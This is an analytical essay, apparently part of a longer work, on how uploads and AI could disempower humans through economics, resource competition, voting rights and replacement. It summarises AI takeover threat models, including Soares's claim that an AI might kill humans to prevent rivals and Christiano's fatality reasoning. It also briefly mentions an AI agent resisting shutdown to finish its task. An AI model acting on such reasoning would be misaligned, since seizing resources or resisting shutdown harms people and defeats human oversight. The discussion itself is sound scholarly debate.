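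If digital workers meet those needs, a government loses less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue. Such a state doesn't have to tax its people and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so it can be less responsive to the public. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position.

Humans could lose leverage without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials may fall behind its rivals. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, giving employers even more reason to use machines. Output keeps growing throughout, so the loss is easy to miss. Kulveit and colleagues call the result relative disempowerment if humans stay well off but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment if they can no longer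 meet basic needs, for example because competition from machines has raised the price of land and energy.

Taxing the machines and paying everyone an income would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the state instead of financing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then rely on the state, rather than the economy, to protect them, just as the state had less reason to do so.

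Their paper is about AI, but most of it also applies to uploads. Unlike AI, uploads would be workers and taxpayers with human wishes. A government that depended on them might stay very responsive to its population overall while becoming less and less responsive to the biological part of it.

The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so large oil revenues don't always make a state stop listening to its citizens. Retired people do little paid work but still have a lot of political influence in many democracies, because they vote. However, Norway's government needs Norwegians to run the country, and pensioners have working children who care about them. No government has ever been able to do without its people, so no historical case fully tests the theory.

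In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for treating technology as the main force in history. He objects that every feedback loop in these scenarios makes matters worse, and that societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as a door that people open and can then decide not to walk through. What people believe about AI also matters, even if they are wrong. Just as a rumour that a bank is failing can ruin a healthy bank, fear of AI could start mass movements before AI had done most of what people feared.

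This criticism is a reason to think that a smooth, unnoticed loss of human leverage is less likely. But it is not quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that firms made rich by automation would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička also doesn't show that humans would keep their leverage once machines could do all the essential work. If he is right about opposition, its timing matters a great deal, because strikes and refusals to follow orders are much more effective while employers and armies still need people.

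Jedlička expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". The upheaval could lead to strict limits on digital workers while humans still had the power to enforce them. It could also frighten a government into replacing its police and soldiers with machines sooner than it had planned.

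## Whether digital minds would compete with humans for resources

People who fear that digital minds would use up the resources humans live on make two claims that seem to contradict each other. They argue that digital minds would be dangerous because each needs so little that it could live on wages that would starve a human, and also because they would take so much that humans would run short of energy and land.

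Both claims can be true, because one is about a single mind and the other is about all of them together. A locust eats about two grams of leaves a day, but a large swarm can strip a region of its crops. For digital minds,

total power = power per mind at human speed × number of minds × speed

Speed matters because a mind that runs faster does proportionally more computing. None of this depends on whether the minds are conscious. Whether they would have a moral claim to the resources is a separate question.

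### The power one upload would need

The power that an upload needs at human speed, in watts, is

P = C / E

where C is the number of operations per second that the emulation requires and E is the number of operations a computer can do with one joule of energy.

Nobody knows C, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation can leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated it for several levels of detail in *Whole Brain Emulation*, and most of the experts at their workshop expected one of three levels to be the right one. A model of individual firing neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second. A model that also tracked the electrical state of each part of each neuron would need 10²², because it would have 10¹⁵ compartments, each requiring a thousand operations per step at ten thousand steps a second. Adding the concentrations of chemicals in each compartment would raise the figure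 to 10²⁵. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. A model that averaged the activity of groups of neurons would need only 10¹⁵ operations a second. These are all rough guesses. AI Impacts (2015), a research project that collects such estimates, repeats the three main figures but has not investigated the question in detail.

E is easier to find because NVIDIA gives figures for a 100-megawatt data centre containing 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which went on sale in 2026. At its peak, the centre does 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 2 × 10²¹ on much less precise 4-bit numbers. That works out at 1.6 trillion or 20 trillion operations per joule.

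| What the emulation models | Operations per second | Power with 16-bit numbers | Power with 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 625 watts | 50 watts |
| Individual firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 625 kilowatts | 50 kilowatts |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 6.25 gigawatts | 500 megawatts |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 6,250 gigawatts | 500 gigawatts |

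A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. An upload could need less power than a human body, or more than all the world's power stations now supply.

The table probably overstates what today's computers can do. Four-bit numbers may be too imprecise for modelling neurons, and few programs come close to a chip's peak speed. Memory is also a problem. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of individual firing neurons would take up 8,000 terabytes, and NVIDIA's data centre has at most 42,000 terabytes of fast memory. According to the table, the data centre has enough processing power to run 160 such uploads at human speed, but only five would fit in its memory. Those five could run about 30 times faster than a human if the machine could move their data quickly enough.

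The table implies that 250 Rubin chips would be enough to simulate a human brain at natural speed. According to Schons, the Fudan team's simulation of 86 billion neurons used 14,000 chips and ran at 1/120th of that speed. Running it at full speed would take about 1.7 million of those chips, even with most of the synapses missing. Rubin chips are newer and faster, but that is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

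Later uploads might need far fewer resources than the first ones. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to include more detail than necessary, because researchers would not yet know what they could safely omit.

These power figures also affect the wage argument. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, an upload that drew 625 kilowatts would use $62.50 of electricity an hour. An uploaded contract lawyer could still undercut a human who charged $100, but could not drive pay down to $2. At 6.25 gigawatts, her electricity would cost $625,000 an hour, and nobody would pay for a second copy. Uploads that needed huge amounts of power would therefore probably be too few to crowd anyone out. Competition for resources becomes serious if uploads are cheap to run, because there could then be a great many of them.

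### A billion tiny uploads

Hanson imagined a seven-millimetre upload that would run at 260 times human speed on 16 watts, less power than a human brain uses. He assumed it would need 10¹⁵ instructions a second to run at human speed, the most optimistic figure in the table. On that assumption, its computer would have to be about 10,000 times as efficient as a Rubin chip working with 16-bit numbers. On Rubin chips, the upload would need 160 kilowatts and would not fit in a seven-millimetre body.

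Hanson thought billions of these uploads could live and work in one high-rise building, with plenty of room, if they had enough power and cooling. Each would use about 16 watts, less than an incandescent light bulb. A billion of them would draw 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of 16 large nuclear reactors, and the building would have to get rid of all of it as heat.

More efficient computers would not necessarily reduce the total electricity that uploads use. If engineers halved the power an upload needed, investors could run twice as many uploads on the same electricity, and some jobs that had not been worth the power bill would become profitable. Total demand would fall only if the number of uploads, or their speed, grew by less than efficiency did. Hanson's 1994 argument about copying suggests that their number would grow as long as another copy could earn enough to cover its costs.

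### Electricity for data centres

In data centres, efficiency and total energy demand are already rising together. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reported in April 2026 that the energy used per AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year. But its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also found that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than the year before. More people were using AI, and for harder work. Generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple text question. Replacing every internet search with a simple text query to an AI would use less than 1 per cent of the electricity that data centres consume.

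Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. That would power about 89,000 uploads at 625 kilowatts each, or 89 million at 625 watts. According to the IEA, data centres used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. It expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, which would be about 3 per cent of the total by then and slightly more than Japan uses today. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data-centre demand grew 17 per cent that year, compared with 3 per cent for electricity demand as a whole.

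Computers are nowhere near crowding humans out of the world's energy supply, but their demand is concentrated in a few places. A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the biggest one under construction could use as much as two million households. The IEA reports that communities are opposing new projects and that data centres have become a focus of worries about electricity prices and the environment.

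Residents who complain that data centres raise their electricity prices may be right, depending on local supply and government policy. A data centre is a large, steady customer, so it can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs if the region has spare generating capacity. It can raise bills if supply is tight, especially if the utility builds for a data centre that then uses less power than it requested. Governments can also decide how to split the cost of new power lines between data centres and households.

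Some American developers are avoiding slow grid connections by building their own gas-fired power stations. They still compete indirectly with other users of electricity, because they need gas turbines. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, and they are now in short supply. Digital minds with private power stations could compete with humans in the same way.

These disputes concern ordinary computing that humans own and mostly pay for. They show that shortages can appear locally while computing's share of global electricity use is still small, and that prices, planning rules and public protest affect who gets the electricity. They are not evidence that a digital mind would want more computing for itself or take it from anyone.

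### Two species on one island

Ecologists have a simple model of two species that compete for the same food. Applied to humans and digital minds, it is an illustration and not a forecast. Let H be the number of humans and D the number of digital minds:

dH/dt = r H (1 − (H + αD)/K)

dD/dt = s D (1 − (D + βH)/M)

K is the carrying capacity for humans, the number the available resources could support if there were no digital minds. M is the carrying capacity for digital minds if there were no humans. The growth rates of the human and digital populations are r and s. The overlap coefficient α is the number of humans whose share of resources one digital mind takes up. If α is 0.001, a thousand digital minds displace one person. β measures the effect of one human on digital minds.

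Once the digital population has grown to M, humans can survive only if

K > αM

Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion humans or a trillion digital minds (M), and each digital mind displaced a thousandth of a human (α). Suppose also that digital minds always got what they needed first, so that β was zero. Then αM would be one billion, and the human population would settle at nine billion. If someone built solar farms and data centres over most of the world's farmland, and M rose to 12 trillion as a result, αM would be 12 billion. That is more than the 10 billion humans the Earth could support, so humans would die out, even though each digital mind still took only a thousandth of what a human needs.

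Greater efficiency would not save the humans in this model. If each digital mind needed half as much, α would halve, but the same resources could support twice as many of them, so M would double and αM would stay the same. The outcome for the humans depends on how much of their resources digital minds take in total. If digital minds lived entirely on things that humans don't use, α would be zero and the number of digital minds would not affect the humans.

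The weakest assumption in this example is that β is zero. This gives digital minds first claim on all resources, which is what people would dispute. Unlike squirrels, humans could pass a law reserving farmland and a fixed supply of energy for themselves. If the law could be enforced, digital minds would have to live on what was left. Trade may also make both humans and digital minds better off. Uploads could raise K by designing better crops, or a farmer could sell them electricity and spend the money on food from elsewhere.

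But trade protects people only if they have something to sell. Suppose a family lives off a field it rents for $500 a year, and an upload company offers the landlord $5,000 a year to cover the field with solar panels. If the landlord accepts, the family loses its living without anyone breaking the law. If the family owned the field, it could take the $5,000 itself.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a harsher version of this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Even if both sides would gain by trading their labour, the stronger side might gain more by taking the weaker side's land. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them on their land, but that land was often worth more to the Europeans than anything its inhabitants could have made on it. Yudkowsky is right about the economics, but whether the stronger side takes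 the land also depends on what it wants and whether anyone can stop it.

### Deserts, oceans and space

Digital minds would not need farmland, drinking water or warm houses. They could run on solar power in deserts where hardly anyone lives, or on floating platforms at sea. This would reduce competition with humans a lot, at least at first, but would not eliminate it, because these data centres would still need metals, chips and people or robots to build them.

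Living apart could also make conflict more likely. Hanson advised against banishing uploads to space, the seas or "the attic", because he thought groups that live and trade together are less likely to fight than separate groups. An upload colony with its own power supply would compete less with humans but would have fewer human friends and customers.

Growth is the larger problem. The Earth receives about 170 million gigawatts of sunlight. Data centres use 55 gigawatts, so their demand could double 21 times before it reached that limit. If demand doubled every five years, roughly the rate the IEA expects until 2030, it would reach the limit in a little over a century. If it doubled every 18 months, as output does in Hanson's growth model, it would take about 32 years. Neither rate is likely to last that long, and crops would fail long before computers had captured all the light. But if digital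 minds multiplied quickly and without restraint, resources that look inexhaustible today could run out within a human lifetime.

Digital minds could look for more resources in space. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Some technology enthusiasts conclude that superintelligent machines would have no reason to bother with the Earth.

Resources in space might not prevent competition, because space is slow to reach. Hanson pointed out that colonising it would seem more daunting to fast uploads than to humans. To an upload running at 260 times human speed, a seven-month voyage to Mars would seem to last 150 years, and a message from there would seem to take between 13 hours and four days to arrive. The upload could pause itself for the voyage, but its rivals on Earth would get 150 subjective years ahead. Uploads in a hurry might therefore prefer to use up nearby resources.

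The other difficulty is that humans also need the most attractive resource in space, the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth. A swarm of solar collectors large enough to catch most of its light would leave the Earth in the dark unless the swarm had a gap to let sunlight through.

### Would anyone leave a gap?

If machines surrounded the Sun with solar panels, Yudkowsky estimates that leaving a gap to light the Earth would take 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily spare the money, and he might spend $77 on something he cared about, but he won't send it to you just because he can. Yudkowsky argues that being able to spare something isn't a reason to give it away,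 so machines that didn't care about humans would keep the light for themselves.

He adds that humanity could survive on far less. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Humans need more sunlight than this because crops turn only a small fraction of it into food, but even a thousand times as much would be a small part of the total.

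His colleague Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI wouldn't have to choose between the Earth and the rest of the solar system, because it could use both. He thinks the energy in the Earth's living things would be worth more than the effort of collecting it. He also describes a motive for killing people that is unrelated to energy. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, so an AI that wanted no rivals might find it easier to kill everyone than to guard against them indefinitely.

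Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in the comments. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by something like a month. If an AI would give up so little by sparing humans, even a faint concern for them would be enough reason to do it. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano found it hard to see how anyone could be confident that an AI would lack even that much concern for the civilisation that made it.

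Yudkowsky and Christiano largely agree on how many resources a powerful AI would give up by sparing humans, but they disagree about how likely it is to care about humans at all. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to satisfy that preference by making something it likes better than actual humans.

Whether a digital mind that cares about the Earth would spare it also depends on how it cares. Someone who gives a hundredth of their income to charity, however rich they become, would readily spare the Earth. But someone who likes both the Earth and supercomputers, and always buys whichever they want more, might never spare it, because even a billionth of a vast fortune could buy many supercomputers.

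Uploads seem much more likely to leave the Earth its sunlight than the AI that Yudkowsky has in mind. Helen's husband and son live on the Earth, and she would not need a theory of ethics to want them to have sunlight. Leaving it for them would hardly put her at a competitive disadvantage. A lineage that grew more slowly by one part in a billion would be less than a millionth behind its rivals after a thousand doublings. Hanson expected selection to eliminate frills, but eliminating one this small would take an extremely long time. Uploads could stop caring about humans for other reasons, including having their minds edited or living for centuries among other uploads.

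This argument for optimism works only when most of the available resources are in space. While digital minds are confined to the Earth, the land and energy that humans use are a large part of what is available to them, and sparing these would mean giving up a lot. Helen might gladly give up a billionth of her income for her family's sake, but she and her colleagues might feel differently about giving up a third of theirs to protect the farms of people they had never met.

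War would make leaving resources to humans a greater sacrifice for digital minds at any stage. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. A delay of a few days would make almost no difference to a society in the long run, but one side could lose a war because of it. Rival groups of uploads would face the same pressure, and might take farmland or power stations that they would have left alone in peacetime.

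Estimates of the outcome vary widely and rest mostly on judgment. Yudkowsky and Soares's online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* say that rushing to build AI smarter than humans would most likely produce one that consumes the Earth for resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is less pessimistic, putting the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent if misaligned AI takes over, and expects about half of the people alive at the time to die. Both sources discuss built AI, so their estimates are not forecasts for uploads.

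*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs might well keep humanity alive and treat it decently, but never give it back its power. Supporting humanity would take only a tiny share of their resources. But if AIs collected most of the sun's light and let some through to Earth, people would depend on whoever could cut it off.

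## Whether humans could lose control by granting rights and votes

Humans might also give up their self-determination by consent, because they felt that they owed digital minds their freedom. The argument that this could happen has four steps:

1. Some digital minds will want freedom.
2. People will come to believe that they owe these minds rights.
3. Rights will make the minds rich, and votes will make them a ruling majority.
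4. The new majority may find biological humans wasteful, even if it shares human values.

The first three steps don't require digital minds to be conscious, because people grant rights based on what they believe. An unconscious AI that begged convincingly for its life might win the same rights as an upload that really was afraid. The fourth step concerns well-being, so it makes sense only if digital minds are conscious or can be better or worse off in some other way.

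### Willing servants and minds that want freedom

A willing servant is a digital mind that wants only to serve its owner. It may be conscious and enjoy its work, but it doesn't mind that someone owns it and can switch it off, and it doesn't want wages or a vote. People might protect it from cruelty, as they protect pets, but give it no other rights. A mind that seeks self-determination would object to being property, resist deletion, and want pay, contracts and a say in the laws it lived under.

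Helen, the uploaded civil servant, is the second kind. The docile workaholics that Caplan expects employers to copy would be closer to the first, and many minds could fall between the two.

Digital minds that were content to serve would be less trouble, but people would have reasons to make minds that want freedom. Someone who uploads himself to escape death wants to remain himself, and he wouldn't if the upload were content to be property. A widow who orders a digital likeness of her husband may find it unconvincing if it doesn't care whether she turns it off. Some people also think it would be wrong to create a mind that is happy to be a slave, just as it would be wrong to breed humans who enjoyed slavery. They might insist that any conscious digital mind should have enough self-respect to want its freedom.

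Humans could also lose control by accident. An AI agent might resist shutdown to finish its task, and over many rounds of copying, digital servants whose wishes can change might come to value independence.

The first step is therefore very likely true if anyone makes faithful uploads. For built AI, it depends much more on what developers choose to make and how well they control the result.

### Would people grant the rights?

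People who believe that a digital mind is conscious may still not want it to vote. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The public's median estimates were a 5 per cent chance that some AI already had subjective experience and a 60 per cent chance that one would by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1 and 70 per cent. Both groups would typically give an AI some moral consideration once they were about two-thirds confident that it had experiences.

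But when the survey asked about an AI that respondents were confident had subjective experience, civil and political rights such as voting were among the rights they least wanted to give it. Nearly half of the public did support "computing rights", which include access to energy. Strong majorities wanted such an AI to have responsibilities, such as being accountable for its actions. Most of the public (59 per cent) agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14 per cent disagreed.

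Other results suggest more resistance to the idea of conscious AI. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a survey by Ladak and Caviola in which 44 per cent of people believed AI could never have feelings, 31 per cent were unsure and 25 per cent thought it possible. People were sceptical even about future AI that closely resembled humans. The two results may be closer than they look, because someone who gives a probability of 60 per cent in one survey might still tick "unsure" in another.

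*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports forecasts collected from 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people working on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. For the questions below, participants had to assume that the first conscious digital mind would be an AI system made by machine learning no later than 2040, and forecast what the world would be like ten years after its creation.

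| Forecast | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds persistently say they have positive or negative experiences | 88% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 persistently demand legal protection from harm | 80% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 persistently demand civil rights | 70% |
| Citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% |
| Citizens who favour basic protection from harm | 50% |
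| Citizens who favour civil rights as well | 30% |
| Chance that digital minds' rights are among the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% |

Only a tenth of the forecasters who answered the question about civil rights expected most citizens to support such rights for digital minds. If the forecasters are right, a democracy would probably refuse to give digital minds the vote in the first decade.

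These forecasts deserve limited weight. Caviola and Saad recruited many participants through groups that study digital minds, so the sample probably overrepresents people who think the subject is important. About 50 participants answered each question about public opinion, and their answers varied widely. Ten thousand is also a low threshold, because a single app selling digital friends could reach it. The forecasts are about built AI rather than uploaded humans. A voter who dismisses the idea of chatbots voting may feel differently if his sister uploads herself and loses her right to vote.

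Digital minds could gain rights even if the public refuses to grant them. A court could rule that existing laws on personhood or discrimination cover an uploaded citizen. A legislature could let digital minds own property and sign contracts because this is convenient for business, as it is with corporations. Some writers also favour such rights as a way to keep the peace. Rights like these are hard to take back once people have come to depend on them.

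Suppose a country has 10 million human voters, and 30 per cent of them want to give the vote to all digital minds. A court has already given the vote to uploads of the country's own citizens, and these uploads all support extending it to other digital minds. A referendum on the extension would pass once there were more than 4 million uploads, because 3 million humans and 4 million uploads would match the 7 million humans against. Most humans would have voted against the change, and humans would still make up about 71 per cent of the electorate.

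### Poor minds with votes

On one view, free digital minds would be too poor to threaten anyone. Rights would let them keep what they earned, but if copying had pushed their pay down to the cost of running them, they would have nothing left to buy shares or fund political campaigns. A strike wouldn't help if the employer could copy a worker who didn't want to join.

Some uploads would escape poverty. An upload with a legal right to its own personality could charge a royalty on every copy, and one that bought computers or company shares before wages fell could live off the income. Limits on copying would also raise wages, so a law that stopped uploads from outnumbering humans might make each upload richer.

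More importantly, digital minds could vote even if they were poor. If most voters were digital minds living on subsistence wages, they would have an obvious reason to vote for redistribution, and human savers would be an obvious source of the money. Owning willing servants wouldn't protect those humans from being outvoted, since a person with a thousand servants still has one vote.

Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to a universal basic income. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government has $200 billion a year to share equally among 10 million humans, each of whom can live on $50 a day. A digital mind can live on $50 a year.

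| Digital minds receiving the income | Payment per recipient | Time a human can live on it | Time a digital mind can live on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | 400 days | – |
| 10 million | $10,000 | 200 days | 200 years |
| 1 billion | $198 | 4 days | 4 years |
| 4 billion | $50 | 1 day | 1 year |

At first, an upload that makes a copy would bring its family another $20,000 in payments, while the copy would cost only $50 a year to run, so the number of claimants would rise fast. Unequal payments could be even worse for humans, because a government that spent each $50 where it did the most good would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human.

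The example depends on digital minds being very cheap to run. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, $50 pays for 57 watts for a year, with nothing left for hardware. Only the most optimistic estimate for running an upload on current chips is that low. Four billion such minds would need about 230 gigawatts, roughly four times what all data centres used in 2025. An upload that needed 625 kilowatts would cost more than half a million dollars a year in electricity, so copying it to collect a $20,000 payment would lose money.

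Digital minds with voting rights could quickly gain control of elections. Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and 10,000 uploads who can vote, and the number of uploads doubles every month. After ten months there would be 10.24 million uploads, enough to outvote all the humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a majority would control transfer payments and property rights, so even humans who lived on investments would depend on its goodwill.

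### Limits on copying and shared votes

A country could prevent this by denying digital minds the vote, but Shulman and Bostrom think that anyone tempted to do so should first consider the history of racial supremacy. They use a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Under a second principle, beings that differ only in how they came to exist also have the same moral status. Neither principle requires people to treat every digital mind like a human, because some digital minds would be less like a human than a cat is. But uploads would be very similar to humans, so it would be hard to justify excluding them for being different.

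Limits on copying may be easier to defend. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that anyone could use to turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely restrict it, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money to support each child or by issuing a fixed number of permits. If adults could duplicate themselves, governments would also want to stop the richest candidate from winning elections by making the most duplicates. They could make each person share one vote with all their copies. If these rules would be fair to humans who could copy themselves, they should be fair to uploads.

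A deposit would protect the budget but not the election. Fifty years of support for a digital mind at $50 a year costs $2,500, and a wealthy political party could pay that for millions of new voters. Shared votes would protect the election, because the original 10,000 uploads in the example above and all their copies would still have 10,000 votes between them after ten months, a tenth of one per cent of the total.

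Requiring copies to share a vote is compatible with the principle of substrate non-discrimination, since the rule would apply to humans and digital minds alike. In practice, though, only digital minds would be able to copy themselves, and a rule can target one group without naming it. Literacy tests, for example, were used to keep black Americans from voting even though the tests didn't mention race.

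The principle about origins is harder to reconcile with splitting a vote among copies. A copy with a thousandth of a vote has less say than an otherwise similar upload made directly from a human brain, only because of how the copy came to exist, which it didn't choose. Human twins get a vote each, and a person with nine siblings still gets a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom could answer that equal moral status doesn't always bring an equal vote, since a foreign tourist matters as much as a citizen but can't vote in the country's elections.

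That answer is reasonable for new copies, but it becomes less convincing as they age. After decades of separate work and friendships, two copies of Helen would be different people with different opinions. A government could give each copy a full vote after 18 years, as it does with children, but it would have to choose between counting calendar years and counting years of the copy's own time. An upload running at 100 times human speed would live through 18 years in about 66 days. If the law counted calendar years, the same upload would have to wait 1,800 years of its own time.

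Copies may also matter less than the same number of different people. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) imagines a dying woman, Alice, whose emulation runs many times, identically, on computers sealed off from the world. He asks whether a thousand identical lives are worth a thousand times as much as one. He discusses the view that the repeats add nothing, which he calls replication futility, and a weaker view that they add less than different lives would. He finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion different people would be better than a billion Alices, and he argues that tiny differences between the copies shouldn't change the answer much.

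If Kent's intuition is right, someone could not strengthen a claim on public money just by running the same mind again. This would apply best to the briefly run copies in Shulman's superorganisms, and much less to copies that had led separate lives, whose claim to a vote is hardest to deny.

### Getting more well-being from fewer resources

The fourth step of the argument is that a digital majority might want fewer humans even if it had human values. It relies on a difference in welfare efficiency, the amount of well-being that a being gains from each unit of resources. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly good at this a super-beneficiary. They list nine ways in which a digital mind could become one:

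- It could reproduce very quickly.
- It could live more cheaply than a human.
- It could run faster and fit more life into each year.
- It could spend more of its time in pleasure and less in pain.
- It could feel pleasures more intense than any human's.
- It could have wishes that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.
- It could have stronger wishes than humans do.
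- It could have more of the things that some philosophers think make a life good, such as knowledge and friendship.
- It could be larger or smaller than a human mind, if another size yields more well-being for the same resources.

An ordinary upload could benefit from the first three without any change to its character, but most of the others would require engineers to redesign the mind. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could improve on human happiness, because evolution had little reason to make people happy. Intense pain may have been more useful than intense pleasure, since an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all chance of having offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much.

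In one of their examples, the energy that supports a human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which would make the digital minds 120 times as efficient if all the lives were equally good. Early uploads might be far less efficient. One that drew 625 kilowatts would use as much power as 6,250 human bodies. Running an upload faster wouldn't help much either if doubling its speed doubled its power use.

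Caviola and Saad's participants were sceptical about individual super-beneficiaries. Their median estimate was that 7.5 per cent of digital minds' total welfare would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for it, and the most common answer was zero. But the fourth step doesn't depend on such minds, because a billion ordinary, cheap uploads would be enough.

Shared values might not protect humans. If a small group of people each needed a trillion dollars to live a decent life, most societies would help them up to a point, but would probably stop eventually and might hope that the group had few children. They could reach that conclusion without hating anybody. Uploads with exactly the same outlook could come to see biological humans the same way.

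This is possible, but according to Kent, relatively few people are strict utilitarians, who always choose whatever produces the most well-being, and uploads of ordinary people would start out no different. Helen, for example, would not see her son as an inefficient way to produce well-being. Uploads might also protect humans out of gratitude, respect for the law, or the kind of interest people take in pandas. But these motives have limits. People who love their grandparents don't usually give them the whole family income, and later uploads may not remember any human relatives.

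### Leaving humans one part in ten thousand

As Christiano argued, even slight concern for humans may be enough if supporting them costs almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 0.01 per cent to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries. For a utilitarian, the third division is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. They think ordinary humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

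The compromise works only after enormous growth. Today, 0.01 per cent of the world's output would come to less than $2 a person a year. Output would have to grow 10,000-fold for that share to match what humans have now, and a million-fold for it to give them 100 times as much. If output doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model, growing 10,000-fold would take about 20 years. Until then humans would need a much larger share, which digital minds might be less willing to leave them.

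The bigger difficulty is keeping the agreement in force. Humans would be very rich, but digital minds would outnumber and outthink them, and could cancel the agreement whenever they liked. By Pettit's standard, humans would already have lost their self-determination, even if the digital minds never cancelled it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement and pass that wish on to their successors.

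Many people would object to engineering someone's wishes so that they consent to a law. Shulman and Bostrom answer that programmers have to give a new AI some wishes, so they may as well choose good ones. They add that an AI could lack the hidden, conflicting feelings that might make an engineered human miserable. Neither answer works well for uploads. An upload already has wishes, and changing them would override a particular person's character. It would also have all the hidden feelings of a human. The plan therefore suits built AI better than uploads, which are the minds most likely to demand freedom.

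### Separate countries

Humans and digital minds could instead govern themselves separately. Biological humans might rule the Earth, for instance, and digital minds the rest of the reachable universe. A digital mind could visit a human country, trade with it or work there under certain conditions, but it would vote only at home, like any other foreigner. Humans could still own willing servants and unconscious AI, neither of which would need a vote.

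If digital minds had their own government away from Earth, even a trillion of them couldn't outvote the people living there. They would also be better off than if they lived permanently without a vote in someone else's country.

The border between human and digital countries would be hard to draw at first. Early digital minds would run on computers inside human countries and use human power stations, so a digital state made up of a few server farms would hardly be independent. Uploads would also already be citizens of human countries. If Maria the schoolteacher lost her citizenship when she uploaded, she would lose it because of what she was made of, which the substrate principle forbids. One solution would be to let existing citizens keep their votes when they upload and make all their copies citizens of the digital country. This would still discriminate by origin, but each copy would have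 a full vote somewhere.

Even if humans and digital minds had separate governments, the digital minds might be strong enough to invade. The United States could invade Canada but doesn't, partly because it respects Canadian sovereignty, and digital minds might respect human sovereignty too. But suppose a small country used trillions of dollars' worth of resources per inhabitant while people elsewhere starved. Other countries would put pressure on it, and some people would call for intervention. A civilisation of efficient digital minds could see the Earth in the same way. Separate government would therefore protect humans well only if they could also defend themselves, or if the digital minds would lose more than they could gain by attacking.

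### Whether replacement would be a loss

Some philosophers would not regret humans losing control. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once people can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for them. Shiller assumes that artificial minds could have everything that matters in natural ones, including consciousness, and that engineers could leave out human vices such as cruelty.

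He then appeals to a principle about future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain today, even though the choice also affects who will be born, so the people who suffer would not otherwise have existed. Shiller thinks that if we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain, we should also make it much better when that takes only a small sacrifice. The same land and energy could support far better lives if artificial creatures lived them, so he concludes that letting them replace us would be the good and decent thing to do.

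He does not want anyone to use force, and he does not think anyone should forbid people to have children. Humanity could end over one generation or shrink over many, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

Shiller answers several objections. If imperfection makes life richer, engineers could give artificial creatures the right amount of it, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly that amount. Medicine might improve humans, but they would still need farmland and houses. If human diversity is valuable, artificial creatures could be more varied than humans, and a few people could remain.

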